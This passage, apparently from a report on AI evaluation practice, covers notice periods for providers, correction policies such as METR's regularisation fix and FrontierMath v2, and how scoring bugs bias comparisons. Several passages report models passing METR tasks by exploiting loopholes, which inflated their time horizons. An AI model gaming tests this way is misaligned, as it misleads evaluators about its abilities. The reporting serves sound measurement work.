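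Gemini's error rate also rose by 15 percentage points between the two periods, presumably for reasons unrelated to AlgorithmWatch's complaint. The candidates were different, and Google may have updated the model. Error rates can therefore change a lot for reasons other than notifying the provider.

Copilot improved mostly by refusing more questions, which avoids misleading voters but doesn't inform them. AlgorithmWatch gives about 80% as the share of questions Copilot blocked, both overall and for questions about election processes, but Copilot sometimes blocked as few as 2% of prompts about parties or candidates. The overall improvement may therefore have been smaller than the headline figure suggests. When Copilot did answer, a manual check found clear factual errors in only about 5–10% of its answers.

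Earlier that year, in April 2024, the Berlin non-profit Democracy Reporting International published a test of chatbots' answers about the European Parliament elections. Its *When Misinformation Becomes Disinformation* reports that Gemini and Copilot each got 27 of 100 answers wholly or partly wrong. By June, according to its *Inconsistent and Unreliable*, Gemini was refusing all questions about the electoral process and Copilot had improved somewhat. The public report came before these changes, which suggests that companies may act without private notice. But Google had been restricting Gemini's election answers as a general policy, so, as in the German case, it is unclear whether the report caused the change.

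### Telling a general fix from a narrow one

Retesting only the questions that a model failed gives a misleading result, even if the provider does nothing. Suppose a chatbot has a 20% chance of answering any given question wrongly. A monitor asks 500 questions once each, gets about 100 wrong answers, and sends those 100 questions to the provider. A month later, the monitor asks the same 100 again. The chatbot hasn't changed, so it gets about 20 wrong. The provider can now say that 80% of the errors do not reproduce, and the monitor can say that its notice fixed 80% of them. Both would be mistaken, because repeating all 500 questions would again produce about 100 wrong answers.

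A better design is to show the provider a random half of the failed questions and keep the other half back. Chance affects both halves equally, so the monitor can compare them:

- If the chatbot hasn't changed, it should get about 10 of the 50 disclosed questions wrong and about 10 of the 50 withheld ones.
- If the provider has made a general fix, both numbers should fall.
- If it has fixed only the questions it saw, the disclosed errors might fall to 0 while the withheld ones stay at 10. If seeing the questions had made no difference, all 10 errors would land in the withheld half only about once in 1,700 tries.

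A provider that identified the monitor's account could still find the withheld questions in its logs and fix the model's answers to all of them, so the retest should include some new questions of the same kind.

This comparison can expose a narrow fix, but it can't show whether notice caused a general one, since an update the provider had already planned would also improve both halves. To establish that, a monitor would also need companies that received no notice. Raji and Buolamwini's *Actionable Auditing* (2019) came closer to this. It followed up an earlier audit of software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. The earlier audit had criticised Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii, which received the results before publication. When Raji and Buolamwini retested the three companies' software, its error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage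 points. Software from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

The contrast suggests that being named in an audit makes a company improve. But the companies were not chosen at random, and there are no measurements of Amazon and Kairos from the time of the first audit. The three companies that improved had received both private notice and public criticism, so the study is better evidence for auditing by name than for telling companies first.

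### What happens when a monitor asks for comment

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University, has published emails that show how such requests work in practice. On 18 December 2024 it wrote to AI companies that had signed voluntary promises made at the White House, promises about elections made at the Munich Security Conference, or both. It asked each company for a written statement of its progress, for a report planned for February. Because the Center was asking about promises and had no test results to show, the emails are little help in understanding how companies treat a critical finding, but they are more useful for understanding the practical problems.

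The request set a deadline of "Monday, January 16th", but 16 January 2025 was a Thursday. Three weeks later the chip designer Arm wrote to ask whether the Center meant Monday the 13th or the 16th. Several of the requests had gone to general press addresses, and communications staff wrote some of the replies.

ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, replied the same day with a link to an earlier statement. Arm and the AI company Inflection met the deadline, and Google was a day late. Amazon (2025) wrote a week after the deadline that unexpected absences had delayed its response, and sent its statement on 28 January, 41 days after the request. The Center was still finishing its report and had told Amazon it would welcome anything the company could share.

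The replies also differed in substance. The Center had asked companies to address each numbered promise. Google and Inflection did so for the White House list, while Amazon mostly described its general approach to responsible AI. Readers can compare the replies because the Center published the correspondence. A report that said only "Amazon responded to a request for comment" would not have shown that Amazon's reply was mostly general.

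### Notice periods in security, auditing and ratings

Other fields have had to decide how long notice should last. Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* sets out the deadlines that this team of security researchers gives software makers. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, has published protocols for dealing with them, and its *Obtaining the Views of Responsible Officials* contains the rules for government auditors in general. The European Union (2024) regulates notice for credit ratings, which grade a borrower's ability to repay. It has a separate law for ESG ratings, which grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters.

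| Field | Notice period | Purpose | If the recipient misses the deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software security (Google Project Zero) | 90 days, or 7 if attackers are already using the flaw | Time to fix the flaw | The researchers publish the details |
| US federal audits (GAO) | Usually 7 to 30 calendar days | Correct the draft and record officials' views | The auditors may publish and note the missing comments |
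| EU credit ratings | At least one full working day | Find factual errors | The agency may publish |
| EU ESG ratings | At least two full working days before a first rating | Find factual errors | The agency may publish |

The periods differ because they serve different purposes. A software maker needs weeks to write a fix and send it to its users, and criminals could use the details if they came out first. If the maker releases a fix within 90 days, Project Zero waits 30 days after the fix before publishing the details, so that people have time to install it. The same reasoning applies to a prompt that gets dangerous instructions out of a chatbot, but not to a chatbot that gives the wrong election date, which can mislead people without any secret technique. For most findings about a model's ordinary behaviour, a monitor needs only enough time for a fact-check, which the ratings rules suggest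 takes days.

Project Zero also warns the public during the private period. Since July 2025 it has announced, within about a week of each report, which company received the report, which product it concerns and when the deadline falls. Willis (2025) explained that this helps companies that build on someone else's software, because they can ask about a fix before it reaches them. Willis also argued that the announcement gives attackers nothing useful, since it contains no technical details. A monitor could likewise announce that it has found errors in a chatbot's voting information, give a publication date and hold back the questions.

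The list in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* gives some idea of how companies respond to a firm deadline. On 3 November 2026, the main list of closed reports for the year had 57 entries. Companies had dealt with 54 of them within 90 days, and the median was 42 days. Six more reports had passed their deadline without a fix, and five of those concerned Google's own Android software or Pixel phones. The list can't show how fast companies would have worked without a deadline, but it shows that the team publicly holds its own employer to the same rule as other companies.

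Government auditing standards have the best rules for handling disagreement. Auditors print the written comments of the audited organization's officials, or a summary of them. They must weigh any comments that conflict with the findings. If the comments are valid and the evidence supports them, the auditors change the report. Otherwise, they explain why they disagree. If officials reply only orally, the auditors write a summary and ask the officials to confirm it.

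These auditors also know that giving notice can delay publication. The US Defense Department usually gets 30 days to comment on a draft, but GAO (2025) found that over six months in 2024 the department took 42 days on average, and once took 182. Some reports reached Congress late as a result. GAO issued three reports without the department's comments during those months, which it called an unusual step. An auditor that rarely uses its right to publish on time in effect lets the audited body decide when reports come out.

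The EU's ratings rules address a different concern, that the company may have persuaded the agency to raise its grade. A credit rating must state whether the agency showed it to the rated company and then amended it before publication, but readers aren't told what changed. ESMA's *Disclosure and Presentation of Credit Ratings* (2023), guidance from the EU's financial markets regulator, gives the company at least 24 hours to check the rating before publication. The agency can publish sooner if the company confirms that it has found no errors.

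For ESG ratings, the European Union also requires the agency to provide the underlying data free of charge if the company asks, because a company can't check its rating without knowing what went into it. The duty to give two working days' notice covers a rating's first publication. Under ESMA's *Application of two working day notification period* (2025), it applies to ratings issued from 2 July 2026, and an older rating needs at least one fact-check once the agency updates it. A monitor that asks AI models the same questions every week could hardly run a notice period each time, but it could similarly give providers notice before publishing its first results and again whenever it changes its method.

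The nearest precedent in AI is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-led project that scores AI companies on 100 points about what they disclose. Its researchers let companies see and contest their scores before publication. In the 2024 edition, 14 developers took part, and on average each released information on about 17 points that had not been public before. Review worked well there because the index measures disclosure, so a company that publishes a missing document has become more transparent. In a behavioural test, however, a provider that repairs its chatbot during the notice period does not change the wrong answers the monitor already recorded, so the score for that date should stand.

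### A model policy

A monitor can combine these rules into a policy that keeps most of the benefit of giving providers advance notice. It should publish the policy before it has any findings, so that no provider can claim the monitor invented the rules to target it.

The monitor finishes collecting responses, freezes the data snapshot and has the hash timestamped before it contacts anyone. The provider may then change the model or close the monitor's account, but it can't affect the evidence already collected. If a company later says that the finding doesn't reproduce, the monitor can point to a record that predates the complaint. Freezing the data doesn't protect later tests, though, so a monitor that fears losing its account needs a partner who can send the prompts from another one.

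Every provider in the study receives the same kind of package at the same time. It contains the method, the scoring rules and the provider's own responses with their scores, including the ones that scored well, but not the withheld half of the failed questions. Treating providers equally addresses the complaint that the monitor has favourites, but they still cannot check the scores on the withheld questions. GAO partly solves this problem for sensitive drafts by letting officials read them and take notes with its staff present, then collecting every copy. A monitor could do the same, although a company that has read the questions may remember enough of them to spoil the comparison. It would be simpler to let an outside expert check the withheld scores.

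Five working days seems a reasonable default for the deadline. This is longer than the EU gives rated companies because a provider may have to search its logs. It usually comes to seven calendar days, the bottom of GAO's range. The message should give the deadline's date, weekday, hour and time zone, and go to a named technical contact as well as the press office. If the monitor gets no confirmation within a day, it should telephone. Extensions should be rare and apply to every provider. The monitor publishes on the announced date whether or not it has heard back, and reports which providers didn't reply. A short, fixed period still delays publication, but it limits how long the public has to wait.

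The monitor changes its findings only for factual objections that come with evidence. A provider might show that the monitor named the wrong model version, used an outdated list of candidates as its answer key, or scored a cut-off response as a refusal. Arguments about whether the test was fair, or whether the results matter, belong in the provider's published reply. Some objections contain both kinds of claim and need to be split. In response to the German study, Google pointed out that ordinary users reach Gemini through the app, a fact AlgorithmWatch could address by stating clearly which results came from the API. Google also asserted that its own tests had gone well, which readers could weigh for themselves. The reply also includes any repair made during the notice period, with its date.

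This rule limits pressure on monitors, since a company's lawyers can't get a paragraph removed just because it is embarrassing. But a nervous monitor can still soften the draft before sending it, and a comparison can still be skewed when each company reports only the errors that hurt it.

When the report comes out, the monitor publishes each reply in full and lists every change it made after giving companies notice. Each entry gives the old text or score, the new one, the reason and the company that asked. If nothing changed, the monitor says so. This goes further than the EU's credit-rating rule, and it lets readers spot a monitor that gives in to companies too easily. Companies will sometimes use the reply as free advertising, as some of the statements to the Brennan Center suggest. A word limit for the version printed in the report, with the full text online, would limit this.

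Some weeks later the monitor repeats the disclosed and withheld questions and adds new ones, using the same route as before and, where it can, the consumer app as well. A provider that has fixed only what it saw doesn't get a second private period. Project Zero has followed the same principle since 2020. Security Magazine's *Google announces Project Zero's full 90 day disclosure policy* reports that Project Zero adds an incomplete fix to the existing report and sets no new deadline. The retest addresses the objection about narrow fixes better than a promise from the provider would. The cause of a general improvement will usually stay uncertain, so the monitor should write that the chatbot improved after notice without saying whether the notice was the cause.

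Finally, the policy needs an exception for urgent harm, and the right exception depends on who could use the information. If a chatbot is telling people the wrong voting date two days before the deadline, publication protects them, so the monitor should check the answers against the official source, tell the public and the provider at the same time, and take the provider's objections afterwards. If the finding is a prompt that reliably produces instructions for a weapon, publishing it would spread the danger, so the monitor should tell the provider privately at once and tell the public at most that a serious flaw exists. Project Zero cuts its disclosure period to seven days when attackers are already using a flaw. That limit is sensible here too, although a monitor might keep the prompt itself secret for much longer.

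An exception for urgent findings is open to abuse, because a monitor that wants a headline can call almost anything urgent. The monitor should therefore write down in advance what qualifies, for example a wrong answer that could cause someone to lose their vote, their health or their money before an ordinary notice period ends. Each time it uses the exception, it should publish the reason and have someone outside the team review the decision afterwards. Skipping notice also removes the provider's fact-check, so mistakes are more likely in the reports that people will act on fastest.

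## How monitors have corrected published errors

Showing findings to providers before publication will catch some mistakes. Others surface months later, after journalists have quoted an incorrect figure and researchers have used it in their own work. The monitor then has to correct the figure, explain what happened and tell the people who relied on it.

### METR's extra term

To estimate a model's time horizon, METR fits a curve with two adjustable numbers, the 50% horizon h and the steepness β. METR meant to pick the pair that makes the observed results most likely, which means maximising

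L = Σ w [S log p + (1 − S) log(1 − p)]

The sum runs over the tasks. S is the share of attempts the model passed, p is the chance of success that the curve predicts, and w is a weight that stops large families of similar tasks from dominating. As METR (2026) explained in a note by Alexander Barry, until 3 March 2026 the program maximised something else:

10 × L − β²

The extra term penalises steepness, so every fitted curve came out slightly too flat. Statisticians often add such a penalty on purpose to keep a model from fitting noise when data are scarce, which is called regularisation. Barry writes that pulling the slope towards zero was not well motivated in this case.

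A flatter curve raises the estimated horizon of a strong model and lowers that of a weak one. Suppose a strong model passes 75% of one-hour tasks. Its success rate falls to 50% on longer tasks, and a flatter curve moves that point to even longer ones. A weak model that passes 25% of one-hour tasks reaches 50% on shorter tasks, and a flatter curve moves that point to even shorter ones. The table shows the effect for two invented models, using a true slope of 1 and a flattened slope of 0.9.

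| Invented model | 50% horizon, true slope | 50% horizon, flattened | 80% horizon, true slope | 80% horizon, flattened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (passes 75% of one-hour tasks) | 3 h | 3 h 23 min | 45 min | 44 min |
| Weak (passes 25% of one-hour tasks) | 20 min | 18 min | 5 min | 3.8 min |

The directions of these changes match what METR found, though a real fit would not hold success on one-hour tasks exactly constant. The fix cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. Earlier models' 50% horizons changed less, but their 80% horizons changed more. Claude Opus 4.6's 50% horizon is now 11 hours 59 minutes, so its earlier figure can't have been much above 15 hours. Because newer models tend to be stronger, the penalty had made progress look somewhat faster than it was.

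METR announced the fix on X and added one line to its change log for *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*: "Corrected a regularization mistake that affected our measurements." The line omits the direction and size of the change and the models affected. Barry's note followed 17 days later with the formula and a chart of every model's old and new estimates. Neither the log nor the note names the person who spotted the mistake.

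The code and data are public, and METR keeps versions 1.0 and 1.1 of its estimates online. But it did not give the correction a new version number, so "Time Horizon 1.1" refers to different figures before and after 3 March. The January post that introduced version 1.1 lists Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes and does not mention the later correction.

*(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, an outside reanalysis posted on a discussion forum, had refitted METR's results with a different statistical model. It questioned several of METR's choices but did not mention the penalty. Publishing code and data lets outsiders find errors like this one, but only if they check the part of the analysis that contains the error.

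That reanalysis also shows that a correction can be incomplete. Its author put "(Updated)" in the title, listed the additions at the top and thanked Thomas Kwa of METR for prompting them. In the comments, the author also admitted misdescribing what METR's 80% horizon measures. The main text still contains that error, so only people who read the comments will learn of it.

### Epoch AI's repair of FrontierMath

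Unlike METR's mistake, which was in the analysis, the faults in FrontierMath were in the test itself. FrontierMath is a collection of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. A model gets 1 point if its final answer matches the stored answer and 0 if it doesn't, so a model that solves a problem gets 0 if the stored answer is wrong.

Epoch AI warned readers before it had new scores. On 11 May 2026 it put a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI believed that most of the flags were valid, and promised updated scores once people had checked them. On 12 June it released version 2, which addressed errors in 42% of problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) gives the numbers:

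| Part of the test | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 |
| Tier 4, the hardest | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 |
| Total | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 |

For a month, readers knew that the scores were unreliable but not how they would change. The early warning was useful because the old scores were still on the site, and people were presumably quoting them. Some monitors would be uncomfortable warning readers before they had a replacement to publish, and would prefer to wait. Waiting would have kept readers misinformed, and the final share of faulty problems turned out to be higher than Epoch AI's warning had suggested.

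Version 1 is still available through a link in the change log, and its page for the hardest problems is labeled *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*. The log entry gives the number of problems but not the change in each model's score, which most readers want to know. When a stored answer is wrong, every model that solves the problem loses credit, so correcting the answer should help the strongest models most and may leave their order much the same. A monitor can easily check this after rescoring the answers, and the correction notice is the natural place to report the result.

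Outsiders could hardly have found these errors, because Epoch AI has published only twelve of the problems. OpenAI, which funded the work, has exclusive access to a subset. Epoch AI also had to correct the record on this access in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, acknowledging that it had announced OpenAI's involvement without making the agreement on data access and ownership clear. The correction changed no scores, but readers who knew about the agreement could weigh them differently.

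### MMLU's wrong answers and nobody to recall them

Epoch AI runs FrontierMath, so it could replace the problems and the scores together. Nobody can do that for MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects from chemistry to philosophy. An academic team wrote its more than 14,000 questions, and companies and researchers have since run their own copies and published their own scores.

The errors have been known for years. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024) reports manual checks of random samples of 100 questions, and separates unclear wording and garbled options from wrong official answers. Of the virology questions analysed, 57% contained an error of some kind. If, hypothetically, reviewers found wrong official answers in 63 of 69 disputed questions, that proportion would be a poor estimate for the whole test, because people rarely dispute questions that have sound answers. The 63 questions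 would be under half a percent of the total.

The 2024 paper came with a re-checked subset of the questions, and anyone can use it. But a new answer key doesn't change the old scores in papers, company announcements and leaderboards. A company can't compare its new model with those scores if it switches to the corrected questions, but keeping the original key means knowingly marking some right answers wrong. Both versions are therefore in use, often under the same name.

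Monitors can correct old scores only if someone kept the model's individual answers. Suppose a model got 12,600 of 14,000 questions right, or 90.0%. On the 63 questions with wrong keys in the invented example, it chose the correct answer 50 times and the wrong official answer 8 times. Its corrected total is 12,600 + 50 − 8 = 12,642, or 90.3%. This change is enough to reverse the order of two models that were a tenth of a point apart.

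The individual answers would also show how often a model picks the wrong official answer over the right one on these questions. A model that does so often may have seen the answer key in training. A corrected average alone would show only a slightly lower score.

The Stanford AI Lab points out that checking questions by hand is expensive because each subject needs its own experts. The lab also describes a grader that accepts "4" and rejects "$4.00". Even experts can't find that fault by reading questions and answer keys, because it only shows up in the models' responses.

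MMLU has no owner who can withdraw it, so whoever publishes a comparison is responsible for dealing with errors in its answer key. A monitor that cites MMLU scores can state which version of the key was used for each one, rescore the results for which the models' answers are still available, and mark the rest as uncorrected. This work is tedious, and a monitor has little to gain from repairing someone else's test.

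### Four reasons a published number changes

A monitor may revise a figure because it made an error, adopted a new method, changed its judgement about what counts, or tested a model that had changed. Readers often assume that every revision corrects an error.

| Reason for the change | Example | Status of the old figure |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected error | METR's penalty term | Wrong from the start, so the monitor replaces it and explains why |
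| New method | METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | Still the result of the old method, so the monitor keeps both |
| New judgement about what counts | GPT-5.4 at about 13 hours or about 6 | Depends on the rule, so the monitor publishes both with the rule |
| Changed model | GPT-4 in March and June 2023 | Right for its date, so the monitor adds a new dated figure |

METR (2026) introduced Time Horizon 1.1 on 29 January. The update increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests from its own software, Vivaria, to Inspect, a widely used program from the UK AI Security Institute. It then re-estimated the time horizons of 14 of its 33 models and published the old and new figures side by side.

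| Model | Version 1.0, minutes | Version 1.1, minutes | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 | 3.5 | −35% |

None of these models had improved or got worse. GPT-5's estimate rose by more than half because METR measured it with a different set of tasks, and METR noted that the new estimates mostly fell within the old margins of error. The estimated doubling time of horizons for models released since 2023 also fell, from 165 days to 131.

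METR also tried to separate the effects of the two changes. It ran five models on the old tasks with both programs, then did the same with three models on the new tasks. On the new tasks the difference was tiny (116 minutes against 119 for OpenAI's o3, for example), so the software explained little of the revision. Separating the effects is a good way to introduce a new method, because readers otherwise can't tell which change mattered.

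A single release can both correct errors and change the method, however. For Time Horizon 1.1, METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 old ones, and updated 53. The removed and updated tasks made up 40% of the original set, and METR generally changed them because their descriptions were confusing, they were easy to cheat on, or their scoring had errors. METR disclosed these repairs but did not estimate how much of the change in each model's result came from them and how much from the added tasks.

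METR's estimate for GPT-5.4 fell from about 13 hours to about 6 when it excluded passes that exploited loopholes. According to Smith, whose summary of the results is partly AI-written, the lower figure is what METR's standard scoring gives, which counts such passes as failures. METR was therefore applying an existing rule rather than correcting a published error. Its reviewers use AI models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious attempts, and then several people decide whether to rescore them.

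The choice of scoring rule can change a result far more than any error described in this section. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol's Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) reports that the model's time horizon was 11.3 hours when cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours when it counted as success. METR considers anything above 16 hours unreliable on its current tasks, so the larger figure mainly shows that the result was beyond what the test can reliably measure.

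METR would be correcting an error if it changed a score because a reviewer had misread one of the flagged attempts, but it would be making a new judgement if it decided next year to accept some of the loopholes. It would then have to rescore the older models too before comparing them with new ones.

Errors and choices of method can be hard to tell apart. Barry tested other reasonable ways to fit the curve, and some of them lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35%, more than fixing the mistake had. A curve that gives every model the same slope was among the best at predicting results on tasks left out of the fit. Using the same slope is an extreme form of regularisation that pulls the slopes towards their average, whereas METR's penalty had pulled them towards zero. A penalty can therefore be reasonable, but METR's was a mistake because nobody had a good reason for it. METR was right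 to remove it without also adopting every alternative that might be an improvement.

### What a correction notice should contain

A reader who cited the old figure needs to know whether to change the sentence that cites it. To answer that, a notice should state the old and new figures, the cause, who found the error and when, every other result it affects, and whether the main conclusion still holds. It should also name the data snapshots before and after the change. A short invented notice might read:

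> **Correction, 12 May.** Our report of 2 April said that Model A refused 31% of 400 questions about housing benefits. The correct figure is 24%. Our grading program counted 28 answers as refusals when the provider had cut them off at our length limit. A reader found the error in the raw responses on 6 May. It also affected Model B, whose rate falls from 18% to 17%. We checked Model C and found no affected answers. Model A still refused more often than Model B, but the gap is 7 percentage points, not 13. Version 1.1 of the data contains the new scores, and version 1.0 remains online with the old ones. We have written to the two newspapers that quoted the 31% figure.

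Without the sentence about Model C, readers couldn't tell whether the monitor had checked that model or forgotten it. The words "our length limit" in the notice also show that the monitor caused the error. A vaguer version, such as "a technical issue affected some responses", would leave readers wondering whether the provider had caused it.

METR falls short of this standard because its line in the change log states only that something was wrong. Barry's note supplies most of the missing detail, but a reader has to know the note exists. Epoch AI's entry gives exact counts and a link to the old version but omits the effect on scores. Both organizations could have met the standard with a few more sentences, since they had already done the hard work of finding and fixing the errors.

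### Rules from journals and fact-checkers

Scientific journals have the most developed rules for preserving the published record. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, asks a journal to publish a notice that details the changes and cites the original article. The journal should also post a corrected version with the dates of the changes, archive every earlier version, and mark those versions to show that a newer one exists. METR's January post is not marked in this way.

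The committee reserves corrections for errors of fact and sends matters of debate to the letters page. A monitor could likewise publish and answer a provider's objection to its scoring rule instead of treating it as an error to correct. When correcting an honest mistake overturns a paper's conclusions, the committee allows a journal to retract the paper and publish a corrected replacement. A monitor could do the same with a report whose main conclusion no longer holds, instead of leaving the wrong conclusion in the text and attaching a notice.

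Journals rely much more than fact-checkers do on readers coming back to look for corrections. The International Fact-Checking Network, which certifies fact-checking organisations, requires its members to have a corrections policy that readers can easily find. Members must correct mistakes openly and try, as far as possible, to make sure that people who saw the original also see the correction.

Researchers need a monitor's old figures to stay where they are, and a change log serves them well. The public mostly sees the claim in a news story that the monitor doesn't control, so the monitor has to write to the journalists who reported the claim and post the correction wherever it posted the finding, with the new figure in the first line.

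### Silent fixes and small errors

Some people defend fixing small errors without a notice, because announcing every misplaced comma makes important corrections harder to find and takes time that a small team could use better. This is reasonable for spelling and broken links.

Correcting an error without notice is harder to defend for numbers, because the person who changes a number can't know who has used it. For instance, METR wrote in its January post that the shorter doubling time means progress is 20% more rapid. The doubling time fell from 165 days to 131, which is about 20% shorter, but this makes growth about 26% faster. The error doesn't change any conclusion, and few readers would want a formal notice about it. But somebody may have copied the 20% into a forecast, and adding a dated line to the change log would take METR a minute.

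Another proposal is to announce only changes that exceed the margin of error. Under that rule, METR would not have announced its fix, because the margins on its estimates run to about a factor of two in each direction. But those margins mostly reflect the choice of tasks, and a different selection would tend to move all the models' estimates together. METR (2026) observed in a note on the measure's limits that comparisons between models are therefore somewhat more certain than the individual estimates. The penalty distorted those comparisons, even though its effect was within the margins, because it pushed strong and weak models in opposite directions.

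A better threshold for announcing a correction depends on what the reader would do differently because of it. A monitor would record any change to a published number, score or answer key in a dated log, along with the old value. For a change to a headline, a ranking or a claim about a named company, the monitor would also add a notice at the top of the original report and message those who repeated the original version.

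Version numbers can convey part of this information automatically. The UK AI Security Institute's *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* gives each test a version, such as "4-B", and tells readers to check the change log before comparing scores from two runs if the number differs. If METR had labelled its corrected estimates 1.2, anyone comparing a February figure with an April one would have had the same warning.

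### Whether corrections cost a monitor trust

A monitor may fear that critics will quote its correction notices to damage its reputation. Research on journalism gives some support for this fear. *The Corrections Dilemma*, by Freitag and colleagues, reports experiments in which corrections made people's beliefs more accurate but lowered their trust in the outlet that issued them. A monitor that corrects itself should probably expect to lose some of the general public's trust.

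An error's effect on a scientist's reputation among specialists may depend on who reports it. Lu, Jin, Uzzi and Jones (2013), in *The Retraction Penalty*, found that after a paper was retracted, other researchers cited the scientists' earlier work less, but not when the scientists had reported the error themselves. Scientists who report their own errors may differ in other ways from those who don't, so this doesn't prove that reporting the error protected them. The study also didn't look at monitors of AI models, whose readers include specialists, the public, and companies that have a reason to publicize every mistake.

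The number of corrections is a poor measure of a monitor's quality. Epoch AI knows that 42% of its test problems needed attention because it reviewed them, while a test that nobody has reviewed has no known errors. Readers who penalize monitors for long correction logs therefore favor those that don't check their work. It would be fairer to judge monitors by how serious their errors were, how long they lasted, and whether the monitor or somebody else found them.

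A monitor that repeatedly makes the same kind of error, such as counting cut-off answers as refusals, has a fault in its process, and a well-written notice each time doesn't excuse it. Barry acknowledges in the note that finding one clear mistake "naturally raises concerns that there might be others", and goes on to test the rest of the analysis. That search probably did more to justify confidence in METR's figures than the one-line log entry, and it gave readers a list of what METR is still unsure about, starting with how long its tasks really take people.

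## When an error favours one provider

A monitor can run the same program on every provider's answers and still make a mistake that helps one of them. METR's extra term, for example, favoured strong models over weak ones. Corrections can also bias a comparison, because providers have more reason to report errors that hurt them than errors that help them.

### How a neutral bug takes sides

Suppose a monitor sends 1,000 prompts to each of two providers' models, and each model refuses 200. The scoring program counts refusals by searching for phrases such as "I can't" and "I won't", typed with a straight apostrophe. Provider A's model always uses straight apostrophes, but Provider B's model uses curly ones in 150 of its refusals, so the program misses those.

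| | Provider A | Provider B |
|---|---|---|
| Real refusals | 200 | 200 |
| Refusals with a curly apostrophe | 0 | 150 |
| Refusals the program counts | 200 | 50 |
| Measured refusal rate | 20% | 5% |

The monitor would report that A refuses four times as often as B, although the two refuse equally often and nobody wrote a rule about either company. A bug distorts a comparison only when it affects the providers differently. If both models had used curly apostrophes in three-quarters of their refusals, both would have scored 5%, and the comparison would still have been accurate despite the errors in both scores.

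Which provider benefits depends on the prompts. B looks more open than it is if they are ordinary political questions, and more dangerous than it is if they ask for help building a weapon.

Anyone with the raw responses can find this bug quickly. The program scored 950 of B's responses as answers, but 150 of those are refusals. A reader who opens 20 of the 950 at random has about a 97% chance of finding at least one of these refusals. Comparing it with a refusal that the program counted shows that the two use different apostrophes. The reader can then make the program accept both characters and rerun it, which gives a refusal rate of 20% for each provider. With only the published scores, 5% would look like B's true refusal rate.

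Real changes to grading also affect models unevenly. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that combines several tests into a ranking called the Intelligence Index, replaced the AI models that grade three of its tests. Most models' index scores moved by less than a point, but Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) changed a programming test so that slow but correct code no longer counted as a failure. The old grading applied to every model, but it would have lowered scores most for models that tend to write slow programs.

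### How honest corrections can add bias

Suppose every score a monitor publishes is wrong by 2 points, and errors in a provider's favour (+2) are as likely as errors against it (−2). One provider reports 80% of the errors that hurt it and 10% of the errors that help it. The monitor corrects every error the provider reports. For 100 scores, the result is as follows.

| Error | Scores affected | Corrected | Left uncorrected | Sum of remaining errors |
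|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 points | 50 | 40 | 10 | −20 |
| +2 points | 50 | 5 | 45 | +90 |

The remaining errors add up to +70 points over 100 scores, an average of +0.7. A rival that reports nothing keeps all its errors, but they cancel out, so its average error stays at 0. In general, the average error is e × (h − b) / 2, where e is the size of the errors, h is the share of harmful ones the provider reports and b is the share of beneficial ones it reports.

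Each correction was accurate, and the typical error in the provider's individual scores fell from 2 points to 1.1, but the comparison with the rival became less accurate.

The example assumes that every score contains an error, that all errors are the same size, that the monitor finds none itself, and that every report is correct. If only one score in ten contained an error, the bias would be 0.07 points, which is too small to matter in most rankings. If both providers reported in the same lopsided way, the comparison between them would not be biased, but both would look better than they are.

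No one seems to have directly measured how often AI companies report errors in each direction, so the 80% and 10% are only illustrations. Google objected to the German election study and Anthropic to the American one, and both results had made the companies look bad. These public disputes fit the pattern, but they are weak evidence, because a company that privately told a monitor about an error in its own favour might leave no public trace. Reporting can be lopsided without dishonesty, since engineers naturally study the questions their model failed and have little reason to reread the ones it passed.

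Rivals could correct the imbalance in error reporting, since they have a strong incentive to report errors that help a competitor. They need to see the competitor's responses to find those errors, which is another reason to publish the responses.

### The claim that Claude had got worse

In April 2026 BridgeMind, the company behind the BridgeBench tests, announced on X that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was "nerfed", gamers' slang for deliberately weakened. *Viral BridgeBench Post Claims Claude Opus 4.6 Was 'Nerfed'* (Okoth, 2026) reports that the model's accuracy on a test of how often models make things up had fallen from 83.3% to 68.3% in a week, and its rank from second to tenth.

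The computer scientist Paul Calcraft replied that the first score came from 6 tasks and the second from 30. On the 6 tasks in both runs, Claude had scored 87.6% in the first run and 85.4% in the second, and most of that drop came from one fabrication. BridgeMind had not repeated the runs, so chance could easily explain the drop.

Calcraft's objection defeats the claim, because the 24 extra tasks may have been harder. If the first run consisted of those six tasks, both accounts should give it the same score, but BridgeMind gave 83.3% and Calcraft 87.6%. They may have used different scoring rules, which the raw responses would show.

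BridgeMind's suspicion was reasonable even though its evidence was poor. Later that month Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* described three changes that had made its programming tool, Claude Code, worse for some users:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the tool told the model to reason less by default.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
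- From 16 to 20 April, an instruction to write shorter answers reduced the quality of its code.

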